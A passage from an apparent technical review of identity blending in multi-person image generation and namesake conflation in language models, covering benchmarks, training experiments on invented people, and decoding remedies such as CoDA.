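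The queries for a lizard and a fruit were separate in most layers but overlapped in the layer that handles the finest detail, because the two had similar textures. So subjects can leak into each other because they are the same sort of thing, or only because their surfaces look alike. Any two people are the same sort of thing, and two men of similar age and coloring also look alike. In the cheek example, their scores would be closer together, so the weights would move towards an even split.

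Adding a verbal description doesn't help much because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a person's identity is hard to describe in text and depends on small details. You can tell a model that one animal is ginger and the other gray, but most people couldn't describe the difference between two brothers' noses.

The demonstrations with queries used animals, so applying this explanation to faces is partly an inference. Tian and colleagues' results are at least consistent with it. In Google's Nano Banana Pro, faces blended in 25.3% of pictures, but clothing and general appearance blended in only 3.4%. Clothing and general appearance differ more obviously than faces and are easier to describe.

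### What the average of two faces would match

Many newer systems start from photographs as well as words. A network turns a photo of a face into an embedding. ArcFace, a common face-recognition network, produces an embedding of 512 numbers. Programs usually scale each embedding to length 1 and compare two faces by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

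Some people combine faces on purpose. PhotoMaker, a 2023 image generator, stacks embeddings from several photos of a person to get a better likeness. If the photos show two different people, it draws a new face with features of both, and adding more photos of one person shifts the result towards that person. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! obtained a passport with a photo that blended a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Such a photo is a security risk because face recognition software may accept it as a match for either person.

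A short calculation shows why that could work. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be two people's embeddings, each of length 1, with cosine $c$ between them, and let $\mathbf{m} = (\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})/2$ be their average. Then

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{m} = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad \|\mathbf{m}\| = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

and dividing the first by the second gives the cosine between the average and either person:

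$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{m}) = \cos(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{m}) = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

If the two people look nothing alike ($c = 0$), their embeddings are at right angles and the average lies 45 degrees from each, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.71. If they look somewhat alike ($c = 0.3$), the similarity rises to 0.81.

A score of 0.71 is high. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely faces in generated group pictures resembled the people they were meant to show, and two earlier systems averaged 0.644 and 0.683. An exact average of two unrelated people would therefore resemble each of them more than those systems' faces resembled the right person. A half-and-half blend could score well on a test that compares each generated face only with its own reference photo.

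If a blend is 70% one person and 30% another, and the two are unrelated, its embedding has cosine similarities of 0.92 and 0.39 with theirs. The faces that were mostly Chan's may have been closer to this case, though nobody published embeddings for them.

A generated picture doesn't have to match this calculation, however. In the Obama test, Stable Diffusion received two names and no face embeddings. Attention mixes information patch by patch, so the picture may combine one man's eyes with the other's chin instead of averaging the two whole faces. There may also be no realistic face whose embedding is exactly the average. Even when a system starts from a blended embedding, some of either person's likeness can be lost when the system draws the picture and a recognition network converts it back into numbers. The calculation shows that one face can in principle match two people well, but tests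 are needed to find out how often that happens.

### Group pictures in 2025 and 2026

*MultiHuman-Testbench* (Borse, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested about 30 methods on 1,800 cases with one to five people each, using 5,550 photographs of faces. It matched generated faces to reference faces to give the highest total similarity, and scored any person left without a match as zero. Most methods struggled to draw the right number of people unless they also received a guide, such as the poses. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 made plausible pictures but preserved faces poorly.

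A face can stop resembling one person without coming to resemble another, so a poor likeness isn't always a blend. Tian and colleagues designed MultiBind to distinguish between these two failures. They started with 508 real photographs of two to four people and prepared a reference image of each person and of the empty background. Each system received these images with a description averaging 474 words and had to recreate the original photograph.

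The researchers then compared every generated face with every real face in the photograph. From each similarity they subtracted the similarity between the real people themselves, so that two sisters who look alike wouldn't count as an error. They used human judgments to decide how large the remaining similarity had to be before a face counted as confused with someone else. The results for faces were:

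| System | Correct (% of faces) | Resembles a wrong person (% of faces) | Resembles nobody in the group (% of faces) | Pictures with a blended face (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.0 | 13.1 | 2.8 | 25.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 82.3 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 24.4 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 5.3 | 53.7 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct | 38.7 | 15.6 | 45.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 43.7 | 36.2 | 20.1 | 31.5 |
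| OmniGen2 | 41.9 | 30.7 | 27.5 | 26.5 |

The third and fourth columns roughly correspond to conflation and fabrication in text. In the two best systems, most of the faulty faces resembled another person in the group. HunyuanImage has the lowest blending rate only because it often failed to reproduce anybody's face, which left little to blend.

A picture counts as blended if at least one face in it matches two or more people, and some of these blends are slight. In one example from Tian and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro kept all three people recognizable, with only mild confusion between two of them. The figure of about a quarter also can't be compared with the six in ten from 2023, because the 2023 test used two celebrities' names, while this one used photographs of up to four strangers and a very long prompt.

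Models can also give one person another's whole identity. Tian and colleagues call it a swap when people exchange faces, and dominance when one person's face appears on everyone. OmniGen2, an open system, swapped faces in 18.2% of pictures and let one face dominate in 16.0%. For Nano Banana Pro, the figures were 2.0% and 3.7%. In an example from *MDMR-Bench* (2026), models were asked to give a woman in one picture the pose of a girl in another. DreamOmni2 drew the girl instead of the woman, while Google's newer Nano Banana 2 changed the woman's pose and kept her face.

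Much of this doesn't show up in ordinary quality scores. On one common measure of how closely a picture resembles the original, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 0.85 and Nano Banana Pro 0.87, but Seedream blended faces in twice as many pictures.

A person can also lose their likeness because of a request about someone else. In *Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation*, Al-Edreesi, Al-Gaphari and colleagues (2026) started from 119 pictures of two people and had an open system, UniPortrait, generate each scene again with a reference photo of only one of them. The other person's similarity to their own photo fell by 0.57 on average. Even the score of the person whose photo was supplied fell by 0.24. When the researchers supplied both photos, the two scores were 0.51 and 0.16 higher, respectively, than with one.

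This suggests supplying a photo of everyone in the picture, but UniPortrait also switches to different internal settings when it gets two photos, so the extra photo may not explain all of the improvement. The study compared each generated face only with the person it was meant to show, so we can't tell whether the lost likeness was replaced by the other person's features or by features belonging to neither.

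### MuDI: training on cut-outs

MuDI, Jang and colleagues' method, adapts an existing image model to particular subjects using a few photos of each from the user. A program cuts the subjects out of their backgrounds, pastes pairs together at random sizes and positions, and trains the model on these collages along with the original photos. Because the collages show both subjects intact and side by side, the model learns which features belong to which subject. A language model also supplies a more specific description of each subject, such as "Weimaraner" in place of "dog".

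When it's time to draw, MuDI doesn't start from pure noise. It adds a faint version of a collage to the noise:

$$\mathbf{z}_T = \gamma\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{collage}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the noise and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the collage shows through. Since the first few steps settle the layout, this hint comes when it can do the most good. A large $\gamma$ fixes the subjects' poses as well as their positions.

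Jang and colleagues tested MuDI on eight pairs of similar subjects, such as a corgi and a chow chow. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, compares each subject in the picture with all the references, because a mixed subject resembles more than one. MuDI scored 0.637. Cut-Mix, an earlier method that also trains on collages but without cutting out the subjects, scored 0.432, and DreamBooth, the standard way of teaching a model a new subject, scored 0.371. Human raters judged MuDI successful about twice as often as Cut-Mix. Removing either the training collages or the hint in the noise lowered MuDI's score to about 0.48.

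On an older version of Stable Diffusion, MuDI scored only slightly higher than a rival called Mix-of-Show (0.692 against 0.688) when Mix-of-Show also received an outline of the scene. However, Mix-of-Show's backgrounds were often blurry, and its pictures matched the prompts less well.

MuDI still has trouble with two similar brown teddy bears. With a complicated prompt, it may leave a subject out. For example, it left out the kangaroo when asked for two characters riding bobsleighs. With more than three subjects, it sometimes draws the same one twice. It managed four different objects together more than half the time, but did worse with animals, which looked more alike.

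More importantly for this question, the subjects were animals, toys and other objects rather than people. Success with a corgi and a chow chow is encouraging, but people notice much smaller changes in a human face than in a dog's. Adapting the model to two subjects also took about 90 minutes on one graphics card, a long wait for someone who wants a picture of two friends.

### ID-Patch: marking where each face goes

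ID-Patch is designed for human faces and needs no training for each new person. The user provides a photo of each person and marks where the tip of that person's nose should go. The system computes a face embedding from each photo and turns it into a small colored square that identifies the person. It places each square at the chosen point on a blank canvas or a drawing of the poses, and a second network, ControlNet, uses this canvas to guide where each face appears. The system also converts each embedding into extra tokens and adds them to the prompt. These tokens supply the finer details of the face through cross-attention.

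Zhang and colleagues compared it with two earlier systems on 40 scenes containing one to eight people, with 20 combinations of faces for each scene:

| System | Resemblance to the right person | Faces in the right place (%) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMG with InstantID | 0.644 | 92.6 | 84.8 |
| InstantFamily | 0.683 | 86.2 | 10.0 |
| ID-Patch | 0.751 | 95.8 | 9.7 |

OMG first draws the scene with generic people, then repaints them one by one. This keeps the faces apart, but it takes longer with each extra person, and the new face can clash with what the first stage drew. In one picture, a person kept long hair that nobody in the reference photos had. InstantFamily's code wasn't public, so Zhang and colleagues built and trained their own version, which may have been worse than the original.

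Without the squares, only 34.5% of faces were in the right place, because the system had to guess from clues such as gender and pose. Without the extra tokens, 89.5% of faces were still in the right place, but resemblance fell to 0.565. When the researchers trained both parts together from the start, the squares for different people looked almost the same and correct placement fell to 78.4%. So they trained the squares alone first, which forced the system to make them distinct.

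In the 95.8% figure, a face counts as correctly placed if it resembles its assigned person more than anyone else in the group. The 70/30 blend from the calculation above would pass, scoring 0.92 for resemblance to the right person and 0.39 for the wrong one. The measure therefore detects swaps and the worst blends, but not a face with some of a neighbor's features. The higher resemblance scores suggest that ID-Patch reduced partial blending too, but Zhang and colleagues didn't count it.

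About one face in 24 still resembled another member of the group more than the right person. Faces also look less like the right person as the group grows, partly because each face gets smaller. If a reference photo has strong shadows, the system may treat them as part of the person's face.

Other methods also give each person their own region. *Ar2Can* (2025) plans where people will stand before drawing them, and *AnyPhoto* (2026) ties each identity to a place on a canvas. After the model starts the picture, Borse and colleagues' method finds the region each reference photo affects most and limits the photo's influence to that region, so the user doesn't have to supply positions.

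Forcing subjects apart too strongly causes new faults. *Self-Cross Diffusion Guidance for Text-to-Image Synthesis of Similar Subjects* penalizes overlap between the attention maps of different subjects. *FOCUS* (2025) tested this approach and found that it scored slightly higher than *FOCUS*'s own method on one model, but often gave pictures a cartoonish texture and sometimes added an extra copy of a subject instead of separating the two. Dahary and colleagues saw a similar problem with an earlier method, which separated the kitten from the puppy but left the puppy without a face.

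These methods would have been little help to someone who only typed the prompt about Obama and Chan. MuDI needs photos and time for training, and ID-Patch needs a photo and a position for each person. A user who has only two names depends on how well the model itself avoids blending the two people.

### Whose face is it?

A patient reader can trace each fact in a merged biography to the person it belongs to. A blended face is harder to separate, because a feature such as a chin has no source to check and thousands of people may have a similar one. Software might match the face to both people, even though a friend of either might not recognize them in it.

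The text around a picture can determine whom viewers think it shows, whatever the face looks like. In Chen and colleagues' pictures, both blended men looked mostly like Chan. But if a website published one with a caption naming Obama, readers would take one of the men for Obama and perhaps think it was a bad photo. If the two people weren't famous, readers couldn't tell that anything was wrong. The person whose features went into somebody else's face would probably never find out, and would have trouble proving it if they did.

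Separating the faces doesn't always protect the people in the picture, because it can make a meeting that never took place look real. Chen and colleagues wanted to show how easily someone could fake evidence of a meeting between public figures, and blending was one of the obstacles. They adapted Stable Diffusion with three to five photos of each celebrity from Google searches, which took less than 20 minutes, and added a real photo to guide the scene. They report that this resolved the blending, though they don't give a count to compare with the original six out of ten. Ten academics gave the new pictures an average score of 8.64 out of 10 for how convincing they were.

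## Training models on invented people

MuDI's training helped an image model keep a corgi and a chow chow distinct. Outsiders can't easily use a commercial language model to study whether training can also keep people distinct in text, because they don't know what its training text says about each person, or how often. Researchers have instead trained small models on biographies of invented people, so they know every fact the models could have learned.

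Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, set the pattern for this research. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program turned each profile into six sentences, choosing from about 50 templates for each fact. The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies, taught it to answer questions about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half. The model could answer these new questions only by using what it had learned from the biographies.

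### How a fact becomes attached to a name

With a single biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Changing how the biographies presented the same facts made an enormous difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| Five with different wording, in the same fixed order | 41 |
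| Five with the same wording, in random orders | 70 |
| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal numbers partway through a biography and predict the facts still to come. When the model had seen only one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to the earlier facts instead of the name. It had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who went to MIT works for Meta", which Allen-Zhu and Li call "flawed logic". A question that gives only the person's name leaves out those earlier facts, so the model can't answer it.

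After training on five varied biographies, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly from the name alone. In a version between these extremes, the birth city always followed the birth date but the rest of the order varied. The model predicted the city much better after the date had appeared.

When a person's name is unique, a developer wants the model to attach facts to that name. For namesakes, the "flawed logic" has an advantage, because a birth date and a university can distinguish the two Dick Hanleys, who share a name. The variety that makes facts easy to recall may also teach a model to rely on the name alone. This is an inference, since no two of the 100,000 invented people shared a full name.

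The same caution applies to Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about fame. They added 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Training on the celebrities apparently taught the model to store everyone's facts by name. But the celebrities didn't share names with the original people. If an obscure person did share a celebrity's name, storing facts by name might make the model less accurate about the obscure person.

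### How new people damage what a model knows about old ones

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues tracked the learning process, usually by training a model of 44 million parameters on 64,000 invented people. The model first learned how common each answer was across the population, such as how many people came from each city. Its performance then stalled for a time almost proportional to the number of people. It learned which facts belonged to whom only after this stall.

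As soon as the model could recall facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, though it was less confident than about people who were. Zucchet and colleagues do not determine which people in the training data those answers draw on. If the answers come mainly from people with similar names, some of these errors would be conflation.

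The researchers then trained the finished model on biographies of new people only. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop. Further training on people already in its training data did not cause this collapse, so the harm came from the new names rather than from the extra training.

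The model's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, which suggests that it could still look up a name but that the facts stored under it were damaged. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a tiny network that had no attention and had learned 8,192 pairs of random keys and answers. They conclude that new entries corrupt old ones mostly in the feed-forward layers, which act like a language model's store of facts.

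Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used invented places instead of people to test whether the damage depends on how similar the names are. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers taught a Qwen model which country each place was in, then measured how much it forgot about real places. With a million new places, its accuracy on real ones fell by 39 percentage points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the random labels. The model had learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple shortage of storage space doesn't explain the difference.

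Their explanation treats the model's store as a set of keys and answers. A key $\mathbf{k}$ is the list of numbers by which the model represents a name, and $\mathbf{u}_y$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. One training step on a new fact, with key $\mathbf{k}_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old name by

$$\eta\,\big(\mathbf{u}_y\cdot(\mathbf{u}_a-\bar{\mathbf{u}})\big)\,\big(\mathbf{k}_{\text{new}}\cdot\mathbf{k}_{\text{old}}\big)$$

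where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the average direction of the answers the model currently expects. The last bracket measures how much the two keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the keys for two city-like names overlap. If enough such pushes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy", and the model gives Milan a country that belongs to another place.

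If two people share a full name and nothing else in the text distinguishes them, their keys are identical and the overlap is as large as it can be. Whatever the model learns about one of them, it then learns equally about the other. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this case, but it follows from their formula.

Surrounding words can make the keys differ. *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, which showed the two Georgias separating inside Llama-2, also found that a simple linear classifier could identify which person or thing a mention referred to, scoring around 0.9 out of 1. So "the gannet biologist Helen Marsh" and "Judge Helen Marsh" should interfere with each other less than two mentions of the name alone.

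Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to reduce the damage. They kept a copy of the model from early in training and penalized the model when its next-word probabilities moved away from the copy's. In an experiment with ordinary factual questions, this cut forgetting from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned only about 1% of the new ones. The penalty would probably help less with namesakes. It can keep training on Bergadena from changing the model's answers about Milan, but when the old and new facts belong to the same name, protecting the old answer makes the new one harder to learn.

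### What a model should predict for a shared name

Suppose the training text covers both Helen Marshes, the biologist from Hull and the judge in Toronto, and they differ in every fact. If a share $w$ of the text about "Helen Marsh" concerns the biologist, the best prediction from the name alone is a mixture:

$$P(\text{fact}\mid\text{name}) = w\,P(\text{fact}\mid\text{biologist}) + (1-w)\,P(\text{fact}\mid\text{judge})$$

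Training pushes the model towards this mixture because the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the training text is split equally between the two women, giving each birthplace a probability of 50% results in an average penalty of 0.69. Giving Hull 90% would reduce the penalty to 0.11 when the text was about the biologist but raise it to 2.30 when it was about the judge, for an average of 1.20. The mixture therefore gives the lowest average penalty, even though it describes no real person. More training on the same text wouldn't remove it. The features that mark a name as familiar wouldn't either, since this name is familiar whichever woman the user means.

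A biography needs several facts. If the model draws four facts independently from the mixture, the chance that all four belong to the same woman is

$$w^4+(1-w)^4$$

If the text is split equally between the two women, a biography with four facts has a 1/16 + 1/16, or 1 in 8, chance of describing only one of them, so seven out of eight would merge the two. If 90% of the text concerned the biologist, the chance would rise to only 66%. With an equal split and ten facts, about one biography in 500 would describe only one woman.

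These figures assume that the model ignores what it has already written, which real models don't do. At the other extreme, a model would make full use of every earlier fact. The first fact would still be equally likely to come from either woman, but once the model had written "Hull", only one Helen Marsh in the training text would match. The judge's facts would then have a probability of zero, and the rest of the biography would always describe the biologist. This works only if the earlier facts distinguish the two women, which the birthplace wouldn't do if both were born in Hull.

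Real models presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that, for each fact after the first, a model stays with the same woman with probability $c$ and otherwise draws again from the even mixture. Half of the new draws pick the same woman anyway, so the chance of a consistent biography with four facts is

$$\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)^3$$

This gives a probability of 1 in 8 when $c=0$ and 1 when $c=1$. At $c=0.8$ it gives 73%, so a model that usually relies on its own earlier sentences would still merge the women in more than a quarter of its biographies. Training the model to rely more on earlier facts would do more to keep namesakes separate than teaching it more facts about either of them.

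A program can also always pick the most likely word instead of drawing one at random. If 51% of the text on every fact is about the biologist, the model then writes about her every time. The biography is consistent, but it always leaves out the judge, who was the subject of nearly half the text.

The result is worse if each woman is better known for different things. Obituaries of the biologist might describe her childhood at length, while news reports about the judge cover only her work. With invented shares, and a model that ignores its earlier sentences, the choice would look like this:

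| Fact | Text giving the biologist's (%) | Text giving the judge's (%) | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 70 | 30 | The biologist's |
| University | 60 | 40 | The biologist's |
| Profession | 20 | 80 | The judge's |
| Current city | 10 | 90 | The judge's |

If the model always chooses the most likely answer, it always produces a judge in Toronto who grew up in Hull, so asking again wouldn't expose the error. Random draws would produce a consistent biography about 9% of the time. The problem would disappear if the question included a detail that identified one of the people. It would also disappear if the model fully used its earlier facts, because "Hull" would rule out the judge's profession.

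### Experiments that come close to shared names

Nobody appears to have trained a model on different invented people with the same full name and then checked whether its biographies merge them. The usual datasets leave out such namesakes. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), for example, combines 400 first names with 1,000 surnames to name 10,000 people. Random draws from those 400,000 combinations would have produced about 125 pairs of namesakes, but the researchers excluded them "to ensure disambiguation".

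Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment, in *Formality is Favored*, to find out which sources a model trusts when they disagree. They gave each of 1,000 invented names two complete profiles with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers. In one comparison, five texts in the style of a newspaper described one profile and five in the style of a novel described the other. They treated the profiles as conflicting claims about one person, but the setup would be the same for two people who share a name.

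After training Llama 2 on these texts, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of each fact. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability for 80.1% of birth dates, 63.7% of fields of study, 62.6% of universities, 58.2% of birthplaces and 55.0% of employers. They report only averages and don't say how often all five higher-probability facts for a name came from one profile. But if the tests covered the same names for each fact, the model must have favored the newspaper birth date and the novel's employer for at least 25% of the names, because 80.1 minus 55.0 is 25.1. If the five results were independent, all five facts would have come from a single profile for only about 11% of the names.

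This is evidence that training can leave a model with one person's birth date and another's job as its most likely answers, even though each profile had the same number of texts. But the experiment tested one statement at a time, so it doesn't show what the model would have written in a whole biography, where each fact could influence the next. When the two styles were a newspaper and a scientific report, the preferences ranged from 48% to 56% across the facts, close to the equal mixture in the calculation above.

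In a later experiment, *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave each of 1,000 invented people two biographies that differed only in the university or the employer. The four models they trained gave the second version about half the time, as expected from an even mixture of the two. Inside GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty about the answer fell steadily until layer 40. It then rose again for people with two versions, but kept falling in a comparison model that had seen only one version of each person.

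The model still stored the version it didn't give. When the researchers strengthened the attention heads that supported that version, the model switched to it in 84% to 99% of cases. They suggest that separate circuits hold the two versions and that the more active circuit determines the answer. If the same applies to namesakes, a model that never mentions the lesser-known one may still have stored facts about her, and a better prompt could retrieve them. The evidence is weaker for conflicts about real subjects, where the same intervention worked in only 48% to 78% of cases. Each pair of biographies also differed in only one fact, so the models couldn't have built a composite.

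A shared surname alone can also distort what a model learns. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented people whose surnames partly predicted their other details, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. As the link grew stronger, models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data and declined fewer questions about people who weren't in it. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. Standard methods for detecting wrong answers also became less reliable, because the models were confident in answers that fitted the surname. These errors usually draw on a whole group rather than one identifiable person, so most of them aren't conflation. But the results suggest that a larger model won't necessarily stop relying on a name that only seems informative.

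### Adding identifiers to the training text

The obvious remedy is to give each person a unique label in the training text, as ORCID does for researchers. Systems that work with databases already do this. *Better Together* (2023) trains language models to fill in missing links in Wikidata, where many entries share a name. It adds the entry's description to an ambiguous name and, if the result is still ambiguous, a unique number. *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking* (2021) describes a model that matches names in a text to Wikidata entries, and one of its strategies gives each entry a unique name for the model to write. Both systems show that models can work with such labels, but neither writes biographies, so they don't show that labels prevent merging.

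The best measure of the possible gain comes from Kaplan and colleagues' places. Besides realistic names and random labels, they tried names in which random pieces replaced one or two of the tokens. With 10,000 new places, the results were:

| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost on real places (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |
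| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 |

Even a partial identifier reduced the damage. But these identifiers replaced parts of the name, whereas a person's identifier would have to appear alongside her name, or the model would never learn what she is called. The experiment also measured forgetting rather than merging, and a model can remember two people well and still combine them in one biography.

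Preparing the text takes the most work. Somebody has to decide which Helen Marsh each sentence is about before adding the label, which is the problem the labels are meant to solve. Software could do most of this, but it makes mistakes, as the disagreements between the two Claude models in *Beyond coauthorship* suggest. If a program gave the biologist's label to an article about the judge, training would teach the model a merger that the original text didn't contain.

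Some earlier language models stored a separate embedding for each entity, so that two people with the same name would start from different numbers. This avoids the identical keys in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. But developers need a fixed list of entities and text that identifies the entity behind each mention, such as Wikipedia's linked articles. Storage grows with the list, and anyone not on it gets no embedding. This is a serious drawback here because many people whom models confuse with a famous namesake have no Wikipedia article.

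Labels also don't tell a model whom a user means. Someone who asks for a biography of Helen Marsh won't type her number and may not know that two people have that name. A description such as "Helen Marsh (judge)" is more practical than a number because a user can understand it. If the model writes that description first, it chooses between the two women once, and every later fact can depend on that choice. The model may still choose the wrong Helen Marsh, but the user can see which one it chose and correct it.

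## Changing how the model answers

Labels in the training text can only help models that developers haven't trained yet. Developers can still change how an existing model picks each word, which documents it sees, and whether it answers.

Research on how models pick words starts from an error called knowledge overshadowing, in which a model gives a common fact in place of the rarer one the prompt calls for. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The words "North Korea" determined the answer, and "singer" had no effect.

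### How popularity, length and size affect the error

Zhang and colleagues trained models on statements arranged in pairs of groups. The two groups in a pair shared most of their words, but each had its own distinguishing words and its own correct answer, and one group was larger. They then gave the models prompts from the smaller group and measured how often the models gave the larger group's answer. They divided this rate by the models' accuracy on the larger group's prompts to get a relative error rate, $R$.

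They built the statements from random tokens, so they could control exactly how often each fact appeared. The error rate rose with the logarithm of three quantities:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

$P$ is popularity, the number of statements in the larger group divided by the number in the smaller one. $L$ is length, the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number that distinguish the two groups. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven tokens, "singer", distinguishes the groups, so $L$ is 7. $S$ is the number of parameters in the model, and the other letters are constants.

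Because of the logarithm, each doubling of $P$ adds the same amount to the error rate, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. This can't continue once the error rate reaches 100%. An earlier paper by the same group, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reported that Llama-2-7B reached that limit on random tokens, with an error rate of 78.5% at a ratio of 10:1 and 100% at 100:1.

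The result for size is surprising because larger models usually know more. The researchers think that larger models generalize more readily from common patterns and so handle exceptions less well. But the effect of size was small in the one model family they tested at five sizes in 2024. That family's average error rate stayed between 77% and 79% from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then rose to 82% at 2.8 billion. The largest model the researchers trained to test the law had 13 billion parameters, so the law may not hold for current commercial models.

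The law predicted the error rates of models that the researchers trained further on invented facts, with an average relative error of 8%. If it also applies to namesakes, an obscure person is most at risk when the famous namesake has far more coverage and only one word in the request distinguishes them. A user could then reduce the risk by adding details, such as "the judge appointed in Toronto in 2009".

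However, none of the tests involves two real people who share a name. They cover dates, places, gender, negation, logic, arithmetic and proverbs. The closest example is a question to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model named Jared Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. This is conflation, but a shared topic connects the two men, not a shared name, as with Andrej Karpathy and the AlexNet paper.

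*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) later linked overshadowing to particular attention heads. The error appears or recedes as these heads' attention to the rarer fact changes. This suggests that the model often still has the fact, and that a different decoding method might recover it.

### Contrastive decoding

If the model is ignoring a word in the prompt, a program can try to amplify that word. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called CoDA, which compares the model's predictions with and without the word:

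1. The program runs the model on the full prompt, $X$, and records the probability of each possible next word.
2. It hides one word of the prompt, which gives a second prompt, $X'$, and runs the model again.
3. It keeps only the candidates whose probability under the full prompt is at least 1% of the top candidate's.
4. It compares the two sets of probabilities to judge whether the model was neglecting the hidden word. If not, it hides a different word and tries again.
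5. Once it has found a neglected word, it gives each remaining candidate $y$ a new score and picks the highest:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

The subtraction removes what the model would have said anyway. Candidates that are plausible only under the full prompt get a slightly different adjustment, so a tiny probability under $X'$ doesn't inflate their scores.

The gains were large. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the share of exactly right answers changed as follows:

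| Task | Ordinary decoding (%) | CoDA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a proverb with an unusual word that the prompt specifies | 28.8 | 41.9 |
| Answer from a document in which researchers replaced the usual answer | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Give the date of an invented event | 41.4 | 65.0 |
| Complete a rare sequence of random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 |

A Mistral model improved by similar amounts. The second task is the most relevant to namesakes, because a model reading about an obscure person may also have to ignore what it learned in training about a famous person with the same name. Even with CoDA, Llama got nearly three quarters of the answers on that task wrong.

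The method also predicted errors poorly, with accuracy ranging from 18% to 53% across tasks and models, though asking the model whether it was confident did much worse. On two general tests of knowledge and common sense, CoDA lowered Llama's scores by 1.5 and 1.8 points, while three other tests improved slightly. Each hidden word requires another run of the model, and the program needs the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

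### A famous Helen Marsh and an obscure one

Suppose Helen Marsh the gannet biologist, from Hull, is famous, while Helen Marsh the Toronto judge is little known and comes from Winnipeg. A user types "The judge Helen Marsh was born in", and the program has worked out that the model is neglecting "judge". The probabilities in this example are made up:

| Next word | Probability with "judge" | Probability with "judge" hidden | Ratio |
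|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Winnipeg | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| London | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

A program that always picks the most likely word would write "Hull", giving the judge the biologist's birthplace. CoDA subtracts logarithms, which amounts to dividing the probabilities, and picks the word with the highest ratio, "Winnipeg". The model had learned the judge's birthplace but assigned a higher probability to the famous biologist's.

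The recovery depends on "judge" bringing up facts about this judge rather than judges in general. Suppose part of London's share belonged to Ottawa, where Canada's Supreme Court sits, and Ottawa's probability was 0.08 with "judge" and 0.01 without it. Ottawa's ratio would be 8, and CoDA would choose Ottawa over Winnipeg, replacing an answer that mixes up two people with a made-up one.

Now suppose the user types only "Helen Marsh was born in". The program can hide "Helen" or "Marsh", but the two women share both names. Someone who wants the biologist and someone who wants the judge would type the same prompt, and the model would calculate the same probabilities, so no decoding method can tell these users apart. Random draws from the mixture described earlier would sometimes produce "Winnipeg", but no more often for the user who wants the judge than for the one who wants the biologist.

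Models also have trouble with names that are similar but not identical. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, every model failed on all seven such pairs when given only the names. The information needed to tell the people apart has to come from documents or the user.

### Four other remedies

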